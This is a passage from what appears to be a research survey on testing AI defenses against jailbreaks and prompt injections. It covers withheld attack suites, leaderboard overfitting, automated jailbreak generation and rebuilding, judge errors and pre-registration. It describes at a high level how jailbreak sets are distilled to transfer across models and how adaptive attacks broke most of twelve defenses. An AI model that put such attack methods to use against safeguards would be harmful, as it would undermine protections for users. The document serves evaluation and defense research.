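Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with random submissions combined by majority vote, on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. An ordinary leaderboard soon showed a heavily inflated score, while the Ladder's score was inflated by no more than you would expect from the luckiest single submission. Honest competitors also lose little under the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo competition, the ranking hardly changed.

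The rule is weaker if one developer holds several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test set must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the guarantee. Research groups that read one another's papers create much the same problem, even if every group follows the rules. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever submitted them.

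### Why eight families are too few

Thresholdout's guarantee comes from differential privacy, which adds enough noise to an answer that no single item can affect it much. The noise has to grow with the largest change one item could cause. In a suite with eight equally weighted families, the result on one family can change a defense's average score by up to 12.5 percentage points.

The table compares the noise needed to hide one prompt with the noise needed to hide one family, for a single score at a commonly used privacy level ($\varepsilon=1$). It assumes 1,000 prompts in each family.

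| What the noise hides | Number in the suite | Largest effect on the average (points) | Standard deviation of the noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 8,000 | 0.0125 | 0.018 |
| One family | 8 | 12.5 | 17.7 |

Noise of 0.018 points barely changes the scores, but it is too small to hide a defense's results on any one family. If a developer adds a decoder that raises the score on encoded prompts from 50% to 90%, the average over the eight families rises by five points, and the developer can see that the decoder worked. Noise of 17.7 points would hide that gain, along with most real progress. A defense that was truly 10 points better than another on those families would get the lower score about 31% of the time.

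The Ladder has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, 50 defenses all have a true average of 70%, and the luckiest scores about 82% on eight families. With a margin of five points, the Ladder's final score can't be more than five points below the highest score it has received, so it would still show at least 77% on average. A larger margin would reduce the bias but hide more real improvements. Blum and Hardt prove that every reporting rule has a worst-case error at least on the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ independent items, even if developers fix all their submissions in advance.

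Both methods can therefore stop developers from tuning a defense to particular prompts in families they already know about. They do little to protect a claim that the defense works on new families. Protecting that claim depends on testing less often or replacing the withheld families.

### Private tests and selective disclosure

A hidden test can also mislead the public if developers choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed test to memorize. But the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama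 4 release.

They submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck affected the scores. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of roughly 21 points, so the difference was well within the expected error. If those are 95% margins and the errors are independent, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 21 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from picking the best one will be real.

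The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulations give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organizers dispute the 100-point figure but say they plan improvements. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The basic argument, that publishing only the best score introduces bias, doesn't depend on the exact figure.

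The same thing would happen with a sequestered attack suite. Under the earlier assumptions, if a company privately tested ten equally good defenses on eight attack families and published the best score, that score would be about 8 points too high, even if nobody at the company had seen the attacks.

Companies that host their own models also collect the prompts visitors send. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A suite holder can prevent developers from collecting its prompts this way by running the defense on its own machines, as NIST did.

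Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every score lets readers see how many attempts preceded the best one. The holder also needs to record which version it tested. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the Llama 4 model that did so well on the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released to the public.

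## Producing fresh attacks and keeping scores comparable

Secrecy and limited feedback can't keep eight attack families new forever, so a suite's maintainers have to replace them. Fresh attacks are those created or first disclosed after the developer froze the defense. They remove the bias from earlier testing but make scores hard to compare, because 74% on this year's attacks could be better than 80% on last year's.

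### The renewal cycle

1. Freeze the defense. The developer fixes the model's weights, the filters, the thresholds and the system prompt, and gives the tester a copy. A hosted model that its owner can update at any time isn't frozen.
2. Obtain attacks that the developer can't have tuned the defense on. A publication date after the freeze is the simplest evidence, provided the attack wasn't already circulating.
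3. Check that the attacks work on reference systems. If an attack beats nothing, every defense gets credit for stopping it.
4. Score the defense once and report every family.
5. Move the spent attacks to the development set. Developers can then train on them, and the next round needs new ones.

The choice of reference systems in step 3 matters because a suite checked only on weak models may consist mostly of attacks that any strong model would stop without a defense. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition for prompt injections against AI agents, then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the contest. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

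Dziemian and colleagues also found that attacks often failed when replayed on the same model they had beaten. This can make a defense look better than it is. Suppose a tester keeps only attacks that beat the undefended model once, and 60% of them succeed on a second try. A defense that did nothing would appear to stop the other 40%. The tester can avoid this error by rerunning the attacks on the undefended model when testing the defended one, and comparing the defended model's result with that rerun.

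### Where fresh attacks come from

| Source | Cost | Novelty | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly published attacks | Low, if software can rebuild them | Sometimes a new family | High, since the same code runs on every defense |
| Automatically regenerated prompts | Low | New wording, known methods | High |
| Outside red team | High, mostly skilled labor | Potentially high | Low, since people differ and learn |
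| Public competition | Prizes, staff and model use | Many variations on a few ideas | Moderate, since testers can replay the prompts but not the contest |
| Recurring contest that adds attack types | High for the organizers | New types in most rounds | Moderate, since the rules last longer than the attacks |

Nasr and colleagues consider human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defense, but note that large-scale human testing is expensive and that people's skill varies. If a red team finds fewer weaknesses this year than last, the defense may have improved or the team may be less skilled.

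A competition spreads the work of producing new attacks over many people. Dziemian and colleagues ran one with $40,000 in prizes. In three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack, excluding staff and computing costs.

New mechanisms were much rarer than successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies, and two of the three most successful were kinds of social engineering that researchers had discussed for years. One participant used a single template to write 63 successful attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

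Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition quarterly. They give each participating lab the attacks on its own models (step 5 of the cycle) and keep most of the other attack text private. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a similar plan for 4,700 attacks from an earlier competition, with a private leaderboard that later competitions would update.

### Jailbreak Distillation

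*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build a new set of jailbreak prompts on demand. The method starts with 200 harmful requests and uses published attack methods to turn each one into many candidate prompts. It then tries the candidates on four small open models, called development models, and keeps the 500 that jailbreak the most models. Zhang and colleagues used eight attack methods, four for a benchmark of single messages and four for a benchmark of whole conversations.

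On ten models that weren't used in the construction, the single-message prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Zhang and colleagues also tested a wider group of 13 held-out models, and the success rate on ten of them was higher than the average for the development models. The prompts clearly carry over to other models, but their high success rate partly reflects how they were selected, so it doesn't show how often a typical jailbreak works.

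To see whether they could renew the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it without any of the original prompts. The new version ranked the ten models in nearly the same order. The Kendall rank correlation was 0.82, meaning 4 of the 45 pairs of models switched order.

The method therefore renews prompts, but it renews families only when someone adds a new attack method. The stable ranking suggests that the new prompts measure much the same thing as the old ones. Renewing prompts is a good remedy if developers have memorized particular prompts or if the prompts have leaked into pretraining data. It does little about a defense fitted to the eight methods, since developers can run those methods themselves.

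Using an AI system to invent the attacks might add variety, but Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that this can be circular. If the system that writes a test has the same biases as the system being tested, the test may drift toward a narrow set of weaknesses. The researchers recommend using several different models to write the tests.

### Jailbreak Foundry

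A fixed suite starts to fall behind as soon as it is released, because researchers keep publishing new attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap with AI agents that turn a jailbreak paper into a runnable test. One agent reads the paper and writes a specification, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the specification line by line. The system then runs the attack under the paper's own conditions and compares the success rate with the published one.

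Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks this way, in about 28 minutes each. For eight of them, the agents had only the paper's text. The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 points above the published ones, but this average is small because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Regardless of direction, the average gap was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. The system also gave an attack an extra round of repairs only if it fell more than ten points short of its published rate, which pushes the average up.

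Badly rebuilt attacks are the main danger for a tester, because when they fail, the defense will seem to have stopped the original attacks. In a comparison on five attacks, the rebuilt versions succeeded 86.3% of the time when the agents rebuilding them could consult the original code and 66.5% when they couldn't. Testing each rebuilt attack on a reference system catches the worst reproductions.

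Unlike Jailbreak Distillation, this system can add a new family whenever a paper introduces one. But its 30 attacks represent fewer than 30 families. Fang and colleagues classify the attacks by how they search for a prompt and how they disguise the request. The attacks fall into 12 of the 20 possible combinations, and 22 of them use one of two kinds of disguise.

Most of the 30 are also too old to be fresh for a recent defense. For a defense frozen at the end of June 2025, the collection contains 14 fresh attacks, from 12 papers that appeared in the second half of that year. At its average speed, the system could have built all 14 in under seven hours. The agents have made building attacks fast enough to repeat, so the supply of new ideas now limits the number of fresh attacks more than the building work does.

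### New materials in a fingerprint contest

LivDet, a competition for detectors of fake fingerprints, has been held every two years since 2009. Its organizers make fake fingers from materials such as gelatine, latex and wood glue, and have kept adding attack types over the years. According to Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series*, the materials hardly changed in the first three editions, so entrants may have tuned their detectors to them. In 2015 the organizers added some materials to the test that were absent from the training data, and from 2017 they tested only on such materials.

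These materials were absent from the training set the organizers supplied, but they were not always new to the entrants. The 2021 test included a silicone called Body Double, which had been in the 2017 training set. *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (2021) recommends using only the official training data but also accepts detectors trained on other data. An entrant could therefore have trained on an "unknown" material without breaking any rule.

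The 2021 edition also introduced a new way to make fakes, from fingerprints left on a phone screen, and put these fakes only in the test. The three best detectors missed 27.0% of all fakes on average, compared with 4.75% in 2019.

Later editions gave entrants even less training data. *LivDet2023* (2023) supplied only genuine fingerprints, and the 2025 edition supplied nothing. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2026) explain in *LivDet2025* that they wanted to discourage detectors tuned narrowly to the benchmark. Several entrants trained on earlier LivDet data instead, so attacks from past tests became development data, much as in the renewal cycle.

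An attack can remain hard to detect years after it is introduced. One 2025 entrant, JIIOV Technology, had trained its detector partly on data from the 2021 and 2023 editions. The detector missed about 7% of fakes made with the finger owner's cooperation but 46% to 49% of those made from phone screens, a method used in the contest since 2021.

### Comparing scores from different suites

LivDet's miss rate rose more than fivefold between 2019 and 2021, but this doesn't show that detectors got worse, because the fakes, the training data and the entrants had all changed. Detectors missed one material used in both tests, a blend called Mix 1, far more often in 2021, so new materials can't explain the whole rise. Micheletto and colleagues suspect the 2021 training set, which contained nothing like glue. If the organizers had also run the 2019 detectors on the 2021 fakes, they could have measured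 how much harder the new test was.

Rerunning old defenses on each new suite is the most direct way to make scores comparable. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the same idea to put different sets of questions on one scale, with models that answered every question as the link between them. Here is an invented example, with the percentage of attacks stopped:

| | 2026 suite | 2027 suite |
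|---|---|---|
| Defense A, frozen in 2026 | 80 | 62 |
| Defense B, frozen in 2027 | Not tested | 74 |

Defense B scores 12 points higher than defense A on the same attacks, even though B's 74% is lower than the 80% that A scored a year earlier. The comparison is fair only if every attack in the 2027 suite is newer than both defenses. If an attack was published after A was frozen but before B was, it would be new to A, but B's developer could have trained on it.

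Running one old defense on a new suite can show that the suite is harder, but not whether it is harder by the same amount for weak and strong defenses. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined this problem in general AI benchmarks by fitting a line to the scores of systems tested on both an old and a new version of a test. A slope of 1 means that the new version shifts every score by the same amount on the chosen scale, and any other slope means that it stretches or compresses the differences between systems. With six or seven systems in common, the comparison could reliably detect a difference from 1 only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 systems. Few maintainers will keep that many old defenses running, but they can choose ones that range from weak to strong.

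It also helps to keep one or two old defenses in every round, because errors accumulate when maintainers compare only neighboring years. If each yearly comparison has an independent standard error of 5 points, a chain of four comparisons has a standard error of 10 points.

Each defense also needs a paired baseline, the same model tested on the same attacks without the defense. Suppose 15% of attacks succeed against a defended model in both years. If 60% succeeded against the undefended model in the first year and 30% in the second, the defense stopped three quarters of the attacks that would have worked in the first year and only half in the second.

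### Secret anchor attacks

A small group of anchor attacks that stays the same from year to year can also link suites. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a similar mixture for security tests, combining a stable set of tasks for comparison over time with a live set from recent disclosures. The anchors have to stay secret because, as Maple and colleagues point out, developers can train against public prompts.

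Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, work out the statistics for language models, including for refusals of harmful requests. They assume that the chance of a model passing a test item depends only on the model's ability $\theta$ and the item's difficulty $\beta$:

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Nine reference models try each anchor item 40 times to estimate its difficulty, which then stays fixed. The researchers place a new model on the scale by testing it on the anchors, and a new item by testing it on the nine reference models. A model with an ability of 1 would resist attacks of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and attacks of difficulty 1.5 about 38% of the time, but its estimated ability would be the same in both cases.

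The formula assumes that if one attack is harder than another for one model to resist, it is harder for every model, but results from Jailbreak Foundry contradict this. Attacks that try many independent prompts succeeded 50.9% of the time against GPT-5.1, while attacks that keep refining a prompt using the model's replies succeeded 26.8% of the time. The order was reversed against GPT-4, at 45.0% and 71.5%, so no single difficulty scale can fit both models. Training a model against one family would create this kind of difference, so I would trust anchors to correct for harder prompts within a family but not for a change of families.

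Anchors also become less valid with repeated testing. Maintainers can slow this by excluding them from the published score and never telling developers their anchor results. If newer defenses start to do much better on the anchors than on fresh attacks, the anchors have probably leaked or become a tuning target, and maintainers should retire them.

Finally, reports should give the suite version with each score. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for security flaws in code, computes an identifier from its correct answers, the exact versions of the programs it tests on, and its prompts. Correcting any of these produces a new version, and old scores remain valid for the old one. An attack suite's version should also cover the judge and the number of attempts allowed per attack, because changing either can change the scores even if the attacks stay the same.

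### How much a small fresh suite can show

Fresh families are scarce, so a new suite will usually be small. Suppose a share $p$ of all future families would beat a defense, and a tester draws $m$ families at random. The chance that the defense resists all of them is $(1-p)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on $p$ after a perfect result:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/m}$$

| Fresh families, all resisted | Upper limit on the share that would beat the defense (%) |
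|---|---|
| 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 30 | 9.5 |
| 59 | 5.0 |
| 299 | 1.0 |

A single failure raises the limit to 39% with ten families and 15% with 30. The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as resisting a family, such as keeping the attack success rate below 5%.

Even 9.5% of families beating the defense would not be very reassuring, because an attacker who tried seven at random would have about an even chance of finding one that worked.

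A small test suite can easily miss a weakness. The 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry had an average success rate of only 9.1% against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Five of them succeeded at least 20% of the time, including one that succeeded 82% of the time. A tester who picked five of the 30 attacks at random would have had a 37% chance of missing all five of these stronger attacks, and a tester who picked ten would have had an 11% chance.

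All these limits assume that attacks are drawn at random, which is doubtful because researchers tend to publish attacks that work on popular models and run cheaply. In competitions, a few skilled people supply most of the successful templates. Many new attacks also overlap with old ones, so the number of attacks overstates $m$. If the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry amounted to 12 families, one for each combination of search and disguise, a perfect result would give a limit of 22%, not 9.5%. The formula is most useful for showing how little a perfect score on a small suite could prove even if the attacks were drawn at random.

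### Adaptive attacks need their own test

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of twelve defenses with reported attack success rates near zero. Their result shows a limit of static tests that also applies to new attacks that aren't tailored to the defense. It doesn't measure the effect of reusing attacks, because the same gap between reported and adaptive success rates could appear even if each original test had used new attacks only once.

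Jailbreak Distillation's results may include an example. Its prompts succeeded only 7.0% of the time against a version of Llama 3 that, judging by its name, was trained with a defense called Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues found that Circuit Breakers and eleven other defenses were not robust to adaptive attacks.

A developer who wants to claim both kinds of robustness therefore needs both tests, and should run the fresh suite first, while the defense is still frozen. An adaptive attack will usually reveal something to fix, and once the developer changes the defense, the earlier score on the fresh suite applies only to the old version.

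## Writing the test plan down before seeing results

Fresh attacks keep a developer from tuning a defense to the test, but testers still have many choices to make. They can drop a family whose attack code crashed, allow ten attempts per goal instead of one, or switch to a stricter judge, and each choice can move the score. If they choose after seeing results, they may favor the options that give the answer they hoped for, often without noticing. Pre-registration makes this harder by having the team write down its test plan before seeing any results and file a dated copy that it can't change.

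### Pre-registration and registered reports

The practice is common in psychology, medicine and economics. Researchers file a plan with a site such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which timestamps it and can keep it private until they release it. Readers can then see which parts of the analysis the researchers planned and which they added later.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts preregistration to machine learning with two short forms. Researchers fill in the first before training, stating the question, the outcome to predict, how they will split the data, the metrics and the baselines. They fill in the second after tuning but before testing, recording the final model and its settings, any changes to the first form, and whether anyone has already accessed the test data. Two forms make sense because researchers can't know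 a model's final settings before training it.

The choices on the first form can matter a lot. Hofman and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model predicted with almost 100% accuracy whether a social media post would get at least ten reposts. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation.

Hofman and colleagues also watched six PhD students use the forms, then asked what they would do if the test score was disappointing. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as trying new settings. Six students are too few to estimate how common this is, but evidently some people can fill in a form without learning why the test set should be used only once.

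A registered report goes further: reviewers assess the plan, and the journal or conference accepts the paper, before the researchers run the experiments, so a negative result still gets published. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted workshops on this model in 2020 and 2021. *The pre-registration experiment*, the proposal for the first workshop, argues that researchers often leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same failures. For a shared attack suite, registered reports would also show readers how many ideas had failed before one set a record. They are harder to organize, though, because someone has to find qualified reviewers for every plan.

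### When the model can be rerun at will

Because a released language model is always available, a team can run its whole test in private, adjust it until the result looks good, and then register the plan. A medical researcher can't do this with a trial whose patients haven't enrolled yet.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this. Researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with precise rules for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterward. Thomas and colleagues tested this with 11 configurations of prompts and settings on tasks with no real effect to find. In their own registered run, seven configurations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of those did not produce one on the next model. The average wait for a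 new model would have been about two weeks.

Much of this protection probably comes from removing luck. In one task, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries, and choosing the second day at least 53 times counted as a false effect. Coin flips would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so a purely lucky result would disappear on a second try about 69% of the time. Across all the models, false effects actually disappeared 73% of the time. The experiment is weaker evidence about settings that exploit a weakness many models share.

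In a test on withheld attacks, the defense must instead stay fixed while the attacks are new. The team registers its plan before the attacks exist or before an outside party discloses them, then runs the test. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a study of AI models that simulate environments, similarly uses random seeds that could not have existed before registration. A tester could take such seeds from a public lottery draw held after registration. The team could still rehearse with other seeds, but not with the ones used in the registered run.

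### The few registered evaluations so far

Registered evaluations of AI safety and security are still rare, and registered tests of defenses on withheld attacks are rarer. The closest example is *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the commercial model Jev could tell cyberattacks from burst pipes, faulty sensors and normal changes in a simulated water network. Before generating the test data for each round, the researchers froze the question, the code and the hypotheses, and recorded hashes (digital fingerprints) of the question and code. A script analyzed each test set once and did not allow its output to be overwritten. Used test sets then became development data.

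In all four rounds, Jev's F1, averaged over the four causes, was 0.36 to 0.42 higher than a trained classifier's on kinds of event that were absent from the classifier's labels. The second round is weaker evidence because it reused the first round's unseen family, which the team had studied by then. The team also designed all the families itself.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in 20 ways. Their study is a good example of open reporting, though it did not test attacks. After the model's release, they revised the forecasts and filed the new version before looking at the outcomes. They later found two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting each made their own method look worse by comparison. They also reported that their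 forecasts did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a preregistered test of a defense against attacks that plant false passages in a system for answering questions about building rules. The plan required the full defense to at least halve the attack success rate and bring it down to 10% or less. The defense met this target, but every version that included a check on the final answer did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned queries, and these versions lost up to 74 points of accuracy on clean questions. Registering the plan prevented He from changing the target afterward, but didn't ensure that the target was a good one. The plan also set a five-point limit on lost accuracy, which made the loss hard to overlook.

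### How goals, attempts and judges change the score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be compared at all. They require both rates to estimate comparable quantities and to measure those quantities accurately. Published comparisons often fail on the number of attempts. One study reported that its new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for GCG, which appends an optimized string of characters. The new method generated 392 responses per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG generated one. If a single response succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

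$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx 0.98$$

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, which used a different judge, the best jailbreak had an 88% success rate. A defense can look much weaker or stronger depending on how many attempts the tester allows.

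The choice of goals matters too, because a defense will seem to have failed if the model answers harmless requests that the test counts as harmful. Those 160 supposedly harmful requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes can differ between systems. If an attack truly succeeds at rate $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failures, the expected measured rate is

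$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 50% for each of two models. A judge with $t=0.90$ and $f=0.30$ on one model's responses reports 60%. If the same judge has $t=0.76$ and $f=0.16$ on the other's, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, so a check of overall accuracy would not reveal the difference in its errors. Adding a defense can also change $t$ and $f$, and therefore the reported rate, if it changes how the model words its answers.

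*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on the same 1,040 responses to GCG attacks. The success rate against Llama-3 ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. The judge that gave 1.9% rated Llama-2 more vulnerable, at 4.4%, while the judge that gave 7.7% rated Llama-2 less vulnerable, at 3.5%. A human annotator found little difference, with 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. Raising the cutoff on one judge's five-point scale from 3 to 5 lowered the overall rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The paper also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

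Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that testers must state what counts as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each after the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur also shows that a failed attack is evidence that a defense is strong only if the attack was more likely to beat a weak defense than a strong one. If an attack beats weak defenses 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds that the defense is strong by $0.9/0.1=9$. If it still beats weak defenses 90% of the time but beats strong ones 85% of the time, the factor is only $0.15/0.1=1.5$. Testers can estimate the success rate against weak defenses by running the attack on a model they know to be vulnerable.

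### What to fix in advance

A registration for a withheld-attack test should cover at least these items:

- The exact defense, with a hash of its weights, filters, thresholds and system prompt. Otherwise the team could test an improved version under the old name. If each fold retrains the defense, the hash should cover the training code, data and seeds. A plan that depends on a hosted model should also name a replacement, as *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, does.
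- The attack families and the rule for grouping them. Splitting one family into two doubles its weight in the average.
- The withheld families, or the person who will choose them. A developer who chooses late can withhold the families that the defense already handles well.
- The attack budget and stopping rule, including the goals, the attempts per goal and the computing time. A tester who stops when the score looks good will tend to report a score that is too good.
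- The success judge, with its version, prompt and cutoff, and a sample of responses for people to label.
- The benign data and the limit on false positives. Some benign inputs should resemble attacks. When Kisielewicz and colleagues replaced the attack in recent web exploits with a legitimate value, Jev still forwarded 37% of the requests as suspicious.
- One primary score and the result that would support the claim. With three judges and four ways of averaging, a team has twelve headline numbers to choose from.
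- The number of scoring runs, and how to combine them. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, repairing the test software after a held-out model has run cancels that model's held-out status.
- Exclusions, including attacks that crash or that nobody can build. He couldn't build one attack for 7 of 150 targets and counted those as failed attacks, giving a success rate of 14.7%. Leaving them out would have given 15.4%. The difference is small here, but with more missing attacks the first rule could flatter a defense considerably.

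### A sample registration

In this invented example, a team tests a method for training an assistant to resist prompt injections. The team uses six attack families and withholds each one from training in turn.

| Item | Plan registered on 2 March | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Training code, data and seeds fixed by hash; one retrained model per family | As planned |
| Families | Six, grouped by main mechanism | As planned |
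| Attack budget | 200 goals per family, ten attempts each; one success is enough | Completed for five families |
| Judge | Version 3 of a named model, fixed cutoff | Provider withdrew version 3; team used version 4 |
| Benign tasks | 1,000 tasks; refusals at most 3 points above the undefended model in every fold | Largest increase 1.8 points |
| Primary score | Mean attack success rate, equal weight per family | 13.2% over five families |
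| Claim | Mean below 15% | Inconclusive |
| Scoring runs | One per family, with one rerun after a crash | Optimized-suffix attack crashed twice |
| Missing family | Count it as 0%, then as 100%; the claim needs both means below 15% | 11.0% and 27.7% |

The five completed attack families had success rates of 6%, 9%, 31%, 12% and 8%. Without a registered rule for crashes, the team could have dropped the sixth family and reported an average of 13.2%, or counted the crash as a successful defense and reported 11.0%. Under its rule, the team has to report that the test was inconclusive. If it later repairs and runs the sixth attack, it can add the result, labeled as unplanned.

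The change of judge is a deviation from the plan. The team filed a dated amendment before running any withheld attack, explaining that the provider had withdrawn version 3. It also compared version 4's verdicts with saved verdicts from version 3, and the two agreed on 294 of 300 development responses. Readers can decide whether that agreement is close enough. They would have more reason for suspicion if the team had changed judges after seeing the 31% result.

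### Fixing secret attacks with a hash

Publishing the withheld attacks in a registration would defeat the purpose of withholding them. A hash commitment lets an outside tester fix the choice of attacks in advance without revealing them. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

1. The tester puts the attacks, judge settings and scoring rule in a file $m$ and generates a long random number $r$.
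2. The tester publishes the commitment $c=H(r\,\|\,m)$, where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two together.
3. The developer freezes the defense and publishes a commitment to it in the same way.
4. The tester runs the attacks and publishes the results.
5. The tester reveals $r$ and $m$. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches $c$.

The random number keeps the developer from guessing which families are withheld. If the tester hashed only the names of three families chosen from a public list of 30, a laptop could try all 4,060 possibilities in under a second. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a protocol for checking how a developer trained a model, also mixes secret material into its hashes to keep the party being checked from gaming them.

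Once the file is revealed, its attacks can no longer serve as withheld attacks. A tester with more attacks in reserve can commit to each family separately, with its own random number, and reveal only the families used. If the attacks are too dangerous to publish, the tester can show the file to an auditor instead. The same method would let the holder of a sequestered suite prove that it didn't swap attacks after seeing a score.

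A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed. The attacks could still be weak, or the tester could have leaked them to the developer. A tester could also publish several commitments and later reveal whichever gave the preferred result, so the registration should name one commitment per test.

### Private trial runs and public suites

A time stamp on a plan doesn't show what the team tried before filing it. If the test material is available, the team can run everything first and register only the version that worked. It can also file several plans and cite only one. Private registrations make extra plans harder to notice, though teams can have good reasons for privacy, such as protecting ideas. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), for example, used an OSF registration that would stay private until July 2027 unless released sooner.

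Some teams build barriers into their own software. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that learn to represent fluids, the code would not open certain sealed test sets unless the registration was on file and unmodified. This guards against temptation, but a dishonest team could edit the code. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) encrypted its held-out labels and froze its initial plan before generating real-model results. It doesn't call the work formally preregistered because the plan was never posted publicly. Having someone outside the team hold the attacks gives stronger protection.

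Registration also can't remove what a field has already learned from a public suite. A team could register a sound plan for testing a new defense on the 2019 ImageNet-UA attacks and run the test only once, but the team might still have chosen L2 training for the defense because of that method's published scores on those attacks. The team can at least list the published results that influenced the design in the registration. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) similarly discloses that its earlier exploratory tests informed its registered hypotheses and made the later results less novel as predictions.

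Registering a test plan leaves room for exploration. A team can try anything on development attacks, and it can analyze the final results in unplanned ways if it labels those analyses as exploratory. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects safety, lists whether each claim was registered before the runs. Many researchers object that registration slows them down. Some students in Hofman and colleagues' study worried about the time it takes, and one thought it would limit creativity. These concerns are valid early in a project, when nobody knows which attacks or metrics matter.

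People searching for attacks have even less need to register a test plan, because a single reproducible attack disproves a claim of complete robustness, however many attempts failed before it. The meaning of a low attack success rate, however, depends on which attacks the testers ran, how often they tried and what they left out.
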